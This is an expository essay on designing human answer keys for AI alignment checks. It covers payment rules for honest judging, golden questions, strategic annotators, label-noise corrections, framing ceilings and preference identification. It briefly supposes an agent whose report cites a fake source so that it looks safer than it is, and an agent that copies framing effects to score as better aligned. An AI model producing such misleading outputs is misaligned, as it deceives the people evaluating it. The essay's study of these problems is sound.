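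When everyone says "harmless", no judge can gain by changing only her own answer. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, and it is *uninformative* because the answers contain no information about the outputs. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that a slight change to the payments can generally make the honest equilibrium pay more than any other.

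Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) doesn't require the designer to know the probabilities. Each judge gives her own answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule rewards accurate predictions, and it rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. An answer's score is

log(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is geometric. Suppose 40 of 100 judges call an output harmful. Those 40 predicted that 40% would say so, and the other 60 predicted 6.7%, which gives an average prediction of about 14%. "Harmful" was more common than predicted, so it scores log(0.40/0.14), or about 1.1. "Harmless" was less common than predicted and scores about −0.3. A minority opinion can therefore win. This works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so the people who hold an opinion expect it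 to be more common than everyone else does.

| Rule | What judges report | What it assumes | Uninformative equilibria that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | One answer | The designer knows how each answer changes the odds of the others | Everyone gives the same answer, which can pay more than honesty |
| Bayesian truth serum | One answer and a prediction | Many judges who share the same starting beliefs | Everyone gives the same answer, which pays no more than honesty |
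| Multi-task | Answers to several items | The items are interchangeable | Everyone gives the same answer, which pays nothing |

Judges could also swap the labels, saying "harmful" whenever they mean "harmless". *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) argues that no truthful rule can prevent this unless the designer knows the judges' starting beliefs. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that swapping takes coordination and pays no better than honesty, so it is hardly a practical worry.

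A more serious worry is that judges might all base their answers on something easy to see. Suppose everyone says "harmful" whenever an output mentions a weapon, which 10% of outputs do. Their answers about the same output then always match, and their answers about unrelated outputs match 82% of the time, so each judge earns the difference, 0.18 points per item. Honest judges earn a third of that and do much more work. The usual proofs don't cover this case because they assume that judges respond only to the quality the designer has in mind. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that peer prediction can fail when people choose which information to gather.

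### Paying for comparisons

Multi-task rules don't fit pairwise comparisons well, because the pairs aren't interchangeable. If someone prefers reply A to B and B to C, she will probably prefer A to C. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) base a payment rule on this tendency in *Carrot and Stick*. After a judge compares A with B, the designer finds a third reply, C, and two other judges, one who compared C with B and one who compared C with A. If the first judge says A is better, she earns a bonus if the second judge preferred C to B, and pays a penalty if the third preferred C to A. If she says B is better, the bonus and penalty swap.

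If she really prefers A, that is some evidence that A is a good reply and B a bad one. She should then expect C to beat B more often than it beats A. Suppose she expects C to beat B 60% of the time and A 40% of the time. With a bonus and a penalty of two points each, calling A better earns her 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 points on average, and calling B better loses her 0.4.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule, and that it pays more than any other equilibrium in which all judges behave alike, except the one in which everyone reverses their answers. The proof covers the Bradley-Terry model and many other models, but it assumes that judges have similar tastes.

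The researchers tried the rule on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. Over 75% of them would have earned a positive amount with their real answers, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. This shows the assumptions roughly hold for sushi, at least in a group they had picked to be similar (women aged 30 to 49, mostly from the same regions, who took over five minutes to rank the items). But nobody received these payments, so the test can't show how people would respond to them.

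Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, take on pairwise feedback for training language models. In their model, each annotator decides both how much effort to make and whether to report truthfully, and the assumptions about preferences match those of reward modelling. They want a payment rule with three properties:

- *Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility*: answering without looking should not be an equilibrium.
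- *ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility*: a version of the usual condition that honesty is the best response to honesty.
- *Effort Competitiveness*: making an effort should hold its own against saving it.

They propose a rule called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three properties. This is still a research plan, not a theorem. The first property looks especially ambitious because earlier theoretical work showed that rules that compare answers only with one another cannot, in general, avoid some uninformative equilibria. A proof would probably need extra assumptions or a narrower definition of "uninformed".

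Proofs that a scoring rule rewards honesty usually apply to a judge's average score. Many designers would rather pay a bonus to everyone who scores above a threshold, and a judge just below it may then prefer a risky lie to an honest answer with a higher average score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, seek a stronger guarantee, that honesty gives a judge at least as good a chance as lying of beating any threshold. They found that no existing rule naturally provides this without strong assumptions, and designed one that does for questions with two possible answers.

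### How people respond

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, ran the first controlled online experiment on how people play a peer prediction game, with over 3,000 participants. In each small group, every player secretly received a candy from the same house, either M&M's or a gummy bear, and told a clown which one she had got. The two types of house gave out the candies in different proportions, so a player's own candy was a clue to what the others had. The clown paid each player according to how her claim compared with the others'.

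Under the simplest payment rule the researchers describe, honest players earn 0.91 on average, but if everyone claims the same candy, they earn 1.20 or 1.50, depending on the candy. Under rules like this, most players ended up making the same claim. The researchers also tried rules that made unanimity unattractive, for example by paying 0.15 for it and 0.50 for honesty. Players stopped coordinating but still didn't become honest. When pay didn't depend on other players' claims, most players consistently told the truth.

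The result is discouraging, though the setting made coordination easy. The same players met for 20 or 30 rounds, saw a summary of each other's claims, and had been told that a false claim was acceptable. Judges of AI outputs usually work alone. Honesty also took no effort in the game, while judging a long output does, so an incentive would help more there. Still, I don't expect a complicated payment rule to improve on a flat fee for judges who are already willing to be honest.

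Other evidence is more favourable. Gao and colleagues mention a survey by Leslie John and others in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the Bayesian truth serum was used. Lehmann describes a trial by Ezra Karger and others with 1,284 people and ten forecasting tasks. Some participants received no reward for accuracy, some were scored against the real outcomes, and some were told they would earn most by predicting what a panel of "superforecasters" (people with excellent track records) would say. Both rewarded groups were significantly more accurate than the unrewarded group, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But participants may well have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth, which they would not assume about a random fellow judge.

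Lehmann concludes that the evidence for these rules is "sparse and generally weak" and that it is too early to recommend them for practical use. One problem is that most of them are too complicated to explain to participants.

### Hidden test questions and repeats

A designer who mainly worries about laziness can use simpler tools, such as checking a sample of each judge's work. Frangias, Lin and colleagues (2023) base payments for comparisons on verifying some of them in *Algorithmic Contract Design for Crowdsourced Ranking*. On matters of taste, however, a careful judge will often disagree with the expert who checks her. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *How Humans Help LLMs* that on three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 answers per person to tell careful judges from careless ones, so a company that could afford this might as well have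 the experts do the judging.

They suggest asking the same person some queries twice instead. If she reads a share η of items carefully and guesses on the rest, her two answers agree with probability

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ measures how inconsistent she is even when careful. With δ = 0.1, someone who reads everything agrees with herself 95% of the time, and someone who reads half agrees 72.5% of the time. But δ can be much larger than that. In the study of chat assistants with stored memories, participants changed 32% of their answers after three days. If they were all reading carefully, δ was 0.64, and the two figures become 68% and 59%. Telling the two judges apart then takes at least six times as many repeats. Rewarding consistency also invites shortcuts, since a judge who always picks the longer reply will never contradict herself.

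The other tool is the *golden question*, a test question with a known answer, hidden among the real ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions need clear answers and should look like the others. They suggest using a few dozen to a hundred of them, and choosing as candidates the pairs on which a reward model is most certain.

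In an experiment on this, 90 online workers each picked the safer reply in nine pairs for £1, plus £0.50 if they got both hidden test questions right. Half the workers got test questions that looked ordinary, while the other half got ones that contained an instruction to pick a particular reply.

| Type of test question | Accuracy on the other seven questions, workers who passed | Workers who failed |
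|---|---|---|
| Looks ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Ordinary-looking questions separated the workers slightly better, by 11 points instead of 7, but with 45 workers per group the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because every worker was offered it and the comparison is only between those who passed and those who failed.

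In theory, a pass mark motivates effort only up to a point. Suppose a judge needs 80% on the test questions and would get 95% if she tried her best. The more test questions there are, the more certain she is to pass, so she can relax until she is only just above 80%. Liu and colleagues prove that this makes extra test questions much less valuable than ordinary statistics would suggest. Going from 25 to 100 questions cuts the remaining randomness in who passes by a factor of only about 2.4. Paying in proportion to the test score works better in theory, but designers who do use a pass mark should set it at the quality they want.

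Ordinary users raise a similar problem, since nobody has vetted them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) filters or weights users' answers, using the difference in performance between models as a quality signal. This would presumably also penalize a user who sincerely likes the weaker model's style.

### Shared mistakes and rare values

All the rules that compare judges with one another reward them for reporting what they think, whether or not it is true, so the payments do not correct systematic error. If every judge mistakes confidence for accuracy, they will agree with each other and still collect their bonuses.

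Scoring rules based on agreement between judges can also punish the one judge who avoids a mistake the others make. Suppose an agent's report cites a source that doesn't exist, and only someone who checks the references will notice. The report looks more polished than most, so other judges call it harmful 5% of the time instead of the usual 10%. Under the rule that subtracts agreement on unrelated items, an honest "harmful" earns 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 points, and a false "harmless" earns 0.95 − 0.9 = 0.05. The judge who did the extra work of checking therefore loses money by reporting the problem. This is about the worst place for an alignment check's incentives to fail, because the outputs that matter most are those that look safer than they are.

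The Bayesian truth serum handles this case better. If 5% of judges notice the fake source and answer "harmful", while the rest predict that only 1% will, that answer is more common than predicted and scores well. The method still requires that a few judges notice the fake source and that the others underestimate how many will say "harmful".

Rare values are different because there may be no mistake to correct. Chen and colleagues give the example of phone buyers, some of whom want the newest technology while others want something cheap and stable. If the payment for someone in the first group depends on the answers of two people in the second, she may earn more by misreporting her preference. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) points out that a payment rule should reward people with opposite tastes for disagreeing, but this first requires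 working out from their answers who has opposite tastes.

The same work suggests using each person's payment to measure the quality of her information. This is risky for an answer key because a designer who drops the lowest earners may be dropping a minority. Whether that is acceptable depends on the judges' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgment, those who provide evidence about some fact, and those who have their own authority as representatives of the public. An unusual answer is probably an error if the judge was hired to apply the company's policy, but nobody has the standing to discard an answer for being unusual if the judge represents the public.

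### Judges who want to influence the result

The discussion so far assumes that judges care only about their pay and time, but some will also care about what happens to the agent. Customer service workers who judge an agent that might replace them have a reason to rate it lower than it deserves, and someone with strong political views may want to push a model towards those views. Payments for honesty would have to outweigh these motives.

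*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that ordinary RLHF rewards exaggeration when labels are noisy enough to reveal how strong a preference is. Someone who mildly prefers cautious replies, and would honestly choose them 60% of the time, gains influence by choosing them every time. Exaggerating more would always help her further, so she has no best report.

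A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting. The median is a simple example. Suppose five judges want an agent's caution set at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Both the mean and the median are 5. If the judge who wants 8 says 10, the mean rises to 5.4 but the median stays at 5. She could move the median only by reporting a number below 5, which would move it further from the 8 she wants.

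A median ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. If three judges would each gain 1 from a policy and two would each lose 10, the median sides with the majority and the group loses 17 overall. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, without protection, a single strategic labeller can pull the trained policy arbitrarily far from what is best for the group. But it also shows that any strategyproof method does *k* times worse than the best policy in the worst case, where *k* is the number of labellers, though the typical loss may be much smaller.

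Payments can also encourage honest answers. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning* (2025) uses Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which charge each person for the loss her answers cause to everyone else. Suppose option A is worth 3 to one judge and 2 to another, and option B is worth 4 to a third. A should win, 5 to 4. If the third judge claims that B is worth 6 to her, B wins, but she has to pay the 5 that the others lost, which is more than the 4 she gained. The paper applies this to dividing up resources, where charging people is natural, but it is hard to imagine charging members of the public for their moral opinions.

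For most answer keys, the easiest way to protect against dishonest answers is to hold a majority vote between two options. Nobody has a reason to misreport in such a vote, as with the one on letting an agent read customers' calendars. The designer should also keep people with a direct stake in the verdict off the panel, or at least report their answers separately.

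## How inconsistent answers limit the verdict

Clear wording and sensible payment make people's answers more consistent, but some inconsistency always remains, and it limits an alignment check in two ways. Random mistakes lower every agent's score, even a perfect agent's, though a designer who knows how often they occur can correct for them. Answers that change with the format or wording of the question limit how high a score can go, and collecting more answers does not raise that limit.

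### What random error does to a score

Suppose that each query has two possible answers and that the person has a settled judgment on all of them. Let *e* be the chance that her recorded answer is a slip, meaning that it differs from her settled judgment. Let *d* be the share of queries on which the agent disagrees with that judgment, which is what the designer wants to know. The agent matches the recorded answer if it agrees with her and she doesn't slip, or if it disagrees and she happens to slip. If her slips are independent of the agent's disagreements,

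measured agreement = (1 − d)(1 − e) + de = 1 − e − d(1 − 2e)

With e = 10%, a perfect agent scores 90%, and an agent that is wrong on 5% of queries scores 86%. Slips therefore lower all scores and push them closer together. At e = 50%, every agent scores 50%.

Inconsistent answers most affect tests that require every answer to be correct, such as the half-space test. With e = 10%, a perfect agent matches all 20 recorded answers with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the test fails about 88% of perfect agents.

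The alternative is to count the agent's misses and fail it if there are too many. Suppose the designer wants an 80% chance of catching an agent with d = 5%, and accepts a 5% chance of failing a perfect one. With a perfect answer key, a single miss proves that the agent is imperfect, so the designer needs 1 − 0.95ⁿ to reach 80%, which takes 32 queries. With slips, a perfect agent misses a share p₀ = e and the other agent misses p₁ = e + d(1 − 2e). The usual approximation for the number of queries is

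n ≈ [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

where 1.645 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. With e = 10%, the designer has to tell a miss rate of 10% from one of 14%, which takes about 390 queries. The perfect agent should then miss about 39 and the other about 55, and a cut-off of 49 comes close to the intended error rates.

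| Error rate *e* | Score of a perfect agent | Chance that it gets 20 out of 20 | Queries needed to detect d = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 32 |
| 5% | 95% | 36% | about 180 |
| 10% | 90% | 12% | about 390 |
| 20% | 80% | 1% | about 1,140 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.1% | about 3,300 |

Repeating queries also helps. If a person answers each query three times, her errors are independent, and the key records her majority answer, an error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%. The designer then needs only about a third as many queries, but three answers to each, so the total number of human answers hardly changes.

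An overall score can hide a much larger distortion when the behaviour being checked is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are harmful and an agent identifies all of them correctly. With e = 10%, 90 of the harmful outputs are labelled harmful in the key, along with 90 of the 900 harmless ones. The agent agrees with the key on 90% of all outputs, but on only 90 of the 180 labelled harmful, so it seems to miss half of the harmful outputs. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) describes the same problem in medical diagnosis. When 10% of patients had the disease, label errors could shift a model's estimated detection rate by up to 37 percentage points, even though the labels were right for at least 90% of sick patients and 95% of healthy ones.

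### Correcting the score

A designer who knows *e* can solve the formula for *d*:

d = (1 − e − measured agreement) / (1 − 2e)

This is a special case of the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to work out how common a disease is from imperfect test results. The general version allows different error rates for positive and negative cases, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it. The estimator's denominator is the sum of the two accuracy rates minus 1, which equals 1 − 2*e* when both error rates are *e*. If the answers are no better than chance, the denominator is zero and the score contains no information about the agent.

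To find *e*, the designer can ask the same people some of the queries twice. Two answers differ if exactly one of them is a slip, so the retest disagreement is

r = 2e(1 − e), which gives e = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

If people change 18% of their answers, *e* is 10%. In the study of chat assistants with stored memories, people changed 32% of their answers, so *e* would be 20%.

Any uncertainty about *e* carries over to *d*. If an agent's measured agreement is 86% and *e* is 10%, then *d* is 5%, meaning the agent is wrong on 5% of queries. If *e* is 8%, *d* is 7.1%, and if *e* is 12%, *d* is 2.6%. For a nearly perfect agent, an uncertainty of 2 points in *e* becomes about 2.5 points in *d* (2 divided by 0.8), however many queries the agent answers. Knowing *e* to within 2 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 550 repeated queries, more than the 390 needed for the test itself, so a designer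 should plan for repeats from the start.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reach the same conclusion about language models that grade other models' answers. Even unlimited graded answers don't remove the uncertainty about the grader's error rates. In one of their examples, getting a confidence interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 answers with human labels. But they treat the human labels as the truth, and a designer measuring errors in the human answers has no better labels to compare them with. The designer can repeat queries instead, but this reveals only the random part of the error.

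#### When slips are not equally likely

The formula for *e* assumes that a slip is equally likely on every query. If people instead never slip on half of the queries and slip 20% of the time on the other half, the average *e* is still 10%, but retest disagreement is 16% instead of 18%. The formula converts that 16% to an *e* of 8.8%, which makes a perfect agent seem wrong on 1.5% of queries.

The corrected *d* also depends on where the agent's disagreements fall. If an agent is wrong on 5% of all queries and the designer uses the correct average *e* of 10%, the corrected *d* is 3.8% when all the disagreements are on hard queries and 6.3% when they are all on easy ones. Estimating *e* separately for close and lopsided pairs removes most of this error. It does not help when the agent and the person make the same mistakes, such as both trusting a fake citation, because the agent's wrong answers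 then count as correct.

Comparing two agents is safer in one respect, because a wrong value of *e* changes the size of the difference between them but cannot reverse it, provided both face the same answer key and slips are independent of what the agents get wrong. This no longer holds when people judge each agent's own outputs, because one agent's outputs may be harder to judge. Suppose agent A is wrong 5% of the time and people misjudge 15% of its outputs, while agent B is wrong 10% of the time and people misjudge only 8% of its outputs. B then scores 83.6% and A scores 81.5%, although B is wrong twice as often.

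*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a correction can fail in this way too. Fiedler had language models grade two other models' answers to exam questions and measured the graders' quality by the denominator of the correction, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models could give high confidence that the worse model is better. Fiedler recommends measuring and reporting each model's error rates separately before trusting any corrected comparison.

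### The ceiling set by format and wording

Now leave slips aside, and suppose that two procedures which ought to be equivalent give opposite answers on a share *f* of items. An agent that gives one fixed answer per item can agree with only one of the two procedures on each of these contested items. Let *a* be the share of all items that are contested and on which it sides with the first procedure. Its agreement is then at most 1 − f + a with the first procedure and at most 1 − a with the second. These add up to 2 − f, so the lower of the two cannot exceed

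1 − f/2

With f = 14%, the ceiling is 93%. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, ratings and comparisons of chatbot replies produced opposite winners for about 14% of pairs, though some of those reversals were probably random error.

Repetition doesn't raise the ceiling, because *f* compares the answers people would settle on under each procedure. Asking again makes those answers more certain without bringing them closer together. The following table combines the two limits for e = 10% and f = 14%, assuming that an ideal agent splits the contested items evenly and the key records the majority of several answers to each query:

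| Answers per query under each procedure | Remaining error rate | Ideal agent's score under each procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 84.4% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 90.6% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 92.3% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 93% |

Only an agent that changes its answers when people change theirs can score above the ceiling. An agent that copied every framing effect could score 100% under both procedures and would look better aligned than one with a consistent view. A designer should therefore be suspicious of an agent that scores above the ceiling.

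To estimate *f*, the designer has to separate it from random error. If two answers under the same procedure differ with probability *r*, and the two procedures are equally noisy, answers under different procedures differ with probability

x = r + f(1 − 2r)

If people change 18% of their answers when the procedure stays the same and 27% when it switches, then *f*, the share of answers the switch really reverses, is 0.09/0.64, or about 14%. The 9-point difference understates *f* because slips hide some of the real reversals.

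Real reversals are hard to tell from noise without repeats under the same procedure. In *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, Braga reexamined the gambling data that Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971. A model in which each person has a single true preference and makes random errors did not fit any of their three experiments. A model in which people have several rankings and draw one at random for each decision can match many of the published results exactly. However, Braga finds the required mixtures hard to justify, and they do not explain why reversals become more symmetrical with practice.

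### Measuring inconsistency in a cycle

Economists have other ways to measure how far someone's choices are from a consistent ranking. The simplest inconsistency is a cycle of three, in which a person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

The *Houtman-Maks number* is the largest number of choices that a single ranking can explain. For the cycle it is two out of three, since dropping any one choice makes the other two consistent. We can calculate the ceiling in the last section the same way. If people answer the same 100 queries under each of two procedures and contradict themselves on 14, the designer has to drop 14 of the 200 answers to make the rest agree, which leaves 186, or 93%.

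The Houtman-Maks number counts mistakes but ignores their size. *Afriat's efficiency index* measures their size, using prices. Suppose the person has $10 to spend on each of three occasions, and the remaining item is too expensive each time:

| Occasion | She buys, for $10 | She could have bought | Cost of the rejected item as a share of her budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, for $9 | 90% |
| 2 | B | C, for $8 | 80% |
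| 3 | C | A, for $9.50 | 95% |

The index is based on how much of the budget we must ignore to remove the cycle. If we assume she had slightly less than $9.50 each time, she could not have bought A on the third occasion, so buying C no longer shows that she prefers it to A. The index is therefore 95%, meaning that her choices are consistent with a stable ranking if we allow her to waste 5% of her money.

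The efficiency index and the Houtman-Maks number can disagree sharply. Someone who makes many one-cent mistakes has a high efficiency index but a low Houtman-Maks number, and the reverse is true of someone who makes one expensive mistake. The efficiency index requires prices, so it usually can't be calculated for judgments of AI outputs. It could work for choices between a quick reply and a better one that takes longer, with waiting time as the price.

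Short consistency tests are easy to pass by luck. *Measurements of Rationality* notes that six of the eight possible combinations of answers to three pairs are consistent with a ranking. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will therefore look consistent 75% of the time, while someone who has a clear ranking but slips on 10% of pairs will produce a cycle 9% of the time. To distinguish slips from real cycles, Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, had 220 people judge each choice four times and found violations of transitivity only about 3% of the time. Real cycles may therefore be a smaller problem for answer keys than reversals between formats.

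Neither measure detects a constant bias, such as always picking the longer reply. Someone whose choices and prices are each consistent but contradict each other also gets a perfect score on both measures, unless the designer analyses the choices and prices together.

### Judging only what every procedure agrees on

A designer can avoid the ceiling by scoring the agent only on judgments that hold under every procedure. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) developed this idea for economic policy in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. They separate the options in a choice from its *ancillary conditions*, such as the order of the options or a number mentioned beforehand, which may affect the choice but should not affect what is good for the person. They call A *unambiguously chosen* over B if the person never chooses B when A is available, under any ancillary conditions.

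This relation cannot form a cycle, as long as people also choose from sets of more than two options. Suppose A were unambiguously chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. If the person had to choose from all three, she would pick one even though an option she supposedly always prefers to it was also available.

Suppose a judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A, but picks A when offered all three. She has now chosen C over A and A over C, so neither is unambiguously chosen over the other. The judgments that A beats B and B beats C still stand. Without the three-way choice, all three pairwise judgments would stand and contradict one another, so an answer key made entirely of pairwise comparisons needs a few three-way choices to resolve its cycles.

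Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other relation makes more distinctions without sometimes overruling a choice the person made. They also prove that small inconsistencies have only small effects, so a designer doesn't lose much by using this rule if people are nearly consistent.

For an alignment check, the result is a *partial order*, a ranking that leaves some pairs undecided. An agent fails a query only if it picks an option that people reject under every procedure. An ideal agent can then score 100%, but the check can no longer distinguish between many agents. If 14 of 100 queries are contested, an agent can answer them in 2¹⁴ (16,384) different ways without losing marks.

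The undecided region can be wide. Suppose people's choices imply that saving a user a minute is worth 50 cents, while the prices they state imply $2. An agent that spends 30 cents to save a minute is right by both standards, and one that spends $3 is wrong by both. If an agent spends $1, the standards disagree, so the check can't determine whether it is right.

#### Is the result too vague to be useful?

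Bernheim and Rangel admit that their relation may be "extremely coarse" when choices conflict severely. Adding procedures can only make it coarser. If each of ten wordings independently reverses the answer on 5% of items, all ten agree on only 60% of items. A designer who keeps adding wordings will eventually have very few items left to test.

They reply that one may argue for discarding some choice situations, and that each one discarded makes the relation more decisive or leaves it unchanged. The best reason to discard one is evidence that people misunderstood their options. For example, if someone chooses differently when part of the information is in writing, and it turns out the room was dark, she may not have been able to read it, so the designer should discard that choice. The same reasoning would justify dropping prices from an answer key if the people who gave them thought they would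 receive whatever price they asked for.

They are more sceptical of other reasons. The answer that most procedures give may not be the right one to follow, because anyone can create more variants of a favoured procedure, and an unusual presentation may be the only one that people understand. Asking people which of their answers should count adds another choice, which may also depend on wording. Bernheim later argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016) that a revised version of the framework is practical.

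Discarding a procedure is a reasonable way to handle inconsistent answers, but it gives the designer a lot of power. Someone who knows how the agent answered can find a reason to discard the procedure that makes it look bad. The designer should therefore write down the grounds for discarding a procedure before testing the agent, and report the verdict with and without the disputed procedures.

A single random slip is also enough to make a choice ambiguous. If someone with a settled judgment answers each query four times and slips 10% of the time, all four answers agree on only 66% of queries, so noise would remove about a third of the answer key. The designer therefore has to estimate the settled answer under each procedure, for example by majority vote, before comparing procedures. Using majority votes to remove slips but not to settle conflicts between procedures is defensible only if the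 two kinds of inconsistency are different.

### Why behaviour alone cannot identify the bias

It would be much better to find out which procedure produces the biased answers and correct them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behavioural data can identify that procedure without further assumptions.

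We can model a person as a reward function *R*, which captures what she wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns what she wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

Suppose someone always picks the more confident of two replies. At least four explanations fit her answers equally well:

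| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Confident replies | Perfectly |
| Accurate replies | She mistakes confidence for accuracy |
| Hesitant replies | She always picks the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She picks confident replies out of habit |

An agent that writes accurate but cautious replies fails her under the first explanation but serves her well under the second. More comparisons of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because all four predict the same answers. The first two could be told apart if she learned which replies were accurate and changed her choices, but only by assuming that the new information corrected her mistake rather than causing another.

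Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't reliably identify what she wants, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The explanation that she wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly, needs about as short a program as any explanation of her behaviour can. So does the explanation that she wants nothing and just behaves that way. A realistic account of her values and biases probably needs a much longer program, since it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Any explanation can also be turned into its opposite by reversing both her wants and the planner that turns them into actions. The two programs are almost the same length, so we can't use simplicity even to tell whether she wants something or wants to avoid it.

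Without any assumption about the planner, for any policy an AI system follows, there is a reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which that policy's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

The argument has two weak points. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would not be a reasonable language, but nobody has a precise definition of a reasonable one. Second, they argue that realistic explanations are long but do not prove it. The basic point survives both objections, because if a language favoured the right explanation, the information needed to design it that way would still have to come from somewhere other than the person's behaviour.

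People judge one another's mistakes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. Designers of answer keys routinely rely on such assumptions. Anyone who shuffles the order of two replies and averages the results assumes that nobody cares which side a reply is on. That assumption is hardly controversial, but treating stated prices as biased and choices as correct is a much more debatable one.

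### Assumptions that make the problem solvable

The most common assumption, which the logistic model makes, is that people choose what they want apart from random noise, with no constant bias.

Economists count unknowns to show why assumptions are needed, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains for models in which people plan ahead. Suppose there are ten situations with three possible actions in each. Behaviour provides two independent numbers per situation, because the three probabilities must add up to 100%, so there are 20 numbers but 30 unknown rewards. Fixing one reward in each situation, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero, leaves 20 unknowns. Reward functions that explain the same behaviour can predict different behaviour in a new environment, so experiments that change the environment can help to choose between them.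 This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because these models already assume how people plan.

Another approach is to measure people's biases on tasks where the experimenter knows what they want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses tasks with known rewards to learn how rewards affect behaviour, then infers unknown rewards from behaviour. The experiments in which people priced a card worth exactly $2 are a simple case. If someone asks $3 for the card, a designer could infer that she overstates prices by half and reduce her other prices accordingly. This assumes she makes the same mistake when she prices something whose value nobody knows, such as compensation for an agent's error. That is plausible for a misunderstanding of the rules but less so for a tendency to overprice long shots, which a card with a fixed value would not reveal.

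#### Limits that more data cannot remove

*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), a theoretical paper, considers feedback that is unreliable in a certain share of situations. If two possible worlds differ only in what is right in those situations, and the feedback looks almost the same in both, a learner with a limited number of queries cannot tell which world it is in, even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers. This limit disappears if something can direct queries to the unreliable situations. For an answer key, this suggests that knowing where people go wrong is more useful than having extra answers, and that a designer should use expert time on the cases where ordinary judges probably err, such as polished reports with fake sources.

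*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats human feedback as a channel with limited capacity. People compress their values into judgments and then express those judgments as answers, and each step can lose information. Telling apart 1,024 equally likely sets of values takes 10 bits. If a person's answers can never convey more than 4 bits about her values, a standard result in information theory implies that any method will pick the wrong set at least half the time. This minimum error rate holds for any amount of data, but only if the total information is capped. Such a cap would exist if some of her values never influenced her judgments. Ordinary slips do not create one, because repetition gradually removes their effect.

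Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) draw a more radical conclusion in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*. They point out that many survey biases, such as the tendency to agree with statements or to pick the first option, do not shrink as the sample grows. They therefore prefer to train AI systems on explicit principles instead of observed behaviour, because they think people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. They still see a role for human data in checking and adjusting a system afterwards.

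Principles would avoid some of the noise in individual answers, but people also have to choose the principles. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known decision problem, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for one side. So judgments about principles can be as unstable as judgments about cases. A designer could collect both kinds of judgment and examine the queries where they conflict.

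#### Letting people signal that an answer misrepresents them

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines what people can do about their own inconsistency. It models a user who decides deliberately whether to open an item but stays on it by impulse. The algorithm is designed to keep her as long as possible. If she stays ten minutes on tempting videos and four on the useful ones she prefers, she has to open fewer than 40% of the tempting ones to make useful videos a better choice for the algorithm, because 40% of ten minutes is four. Skipping tempting videos means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so it is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Short-sighted users end up serving the algorithm's goal instead.

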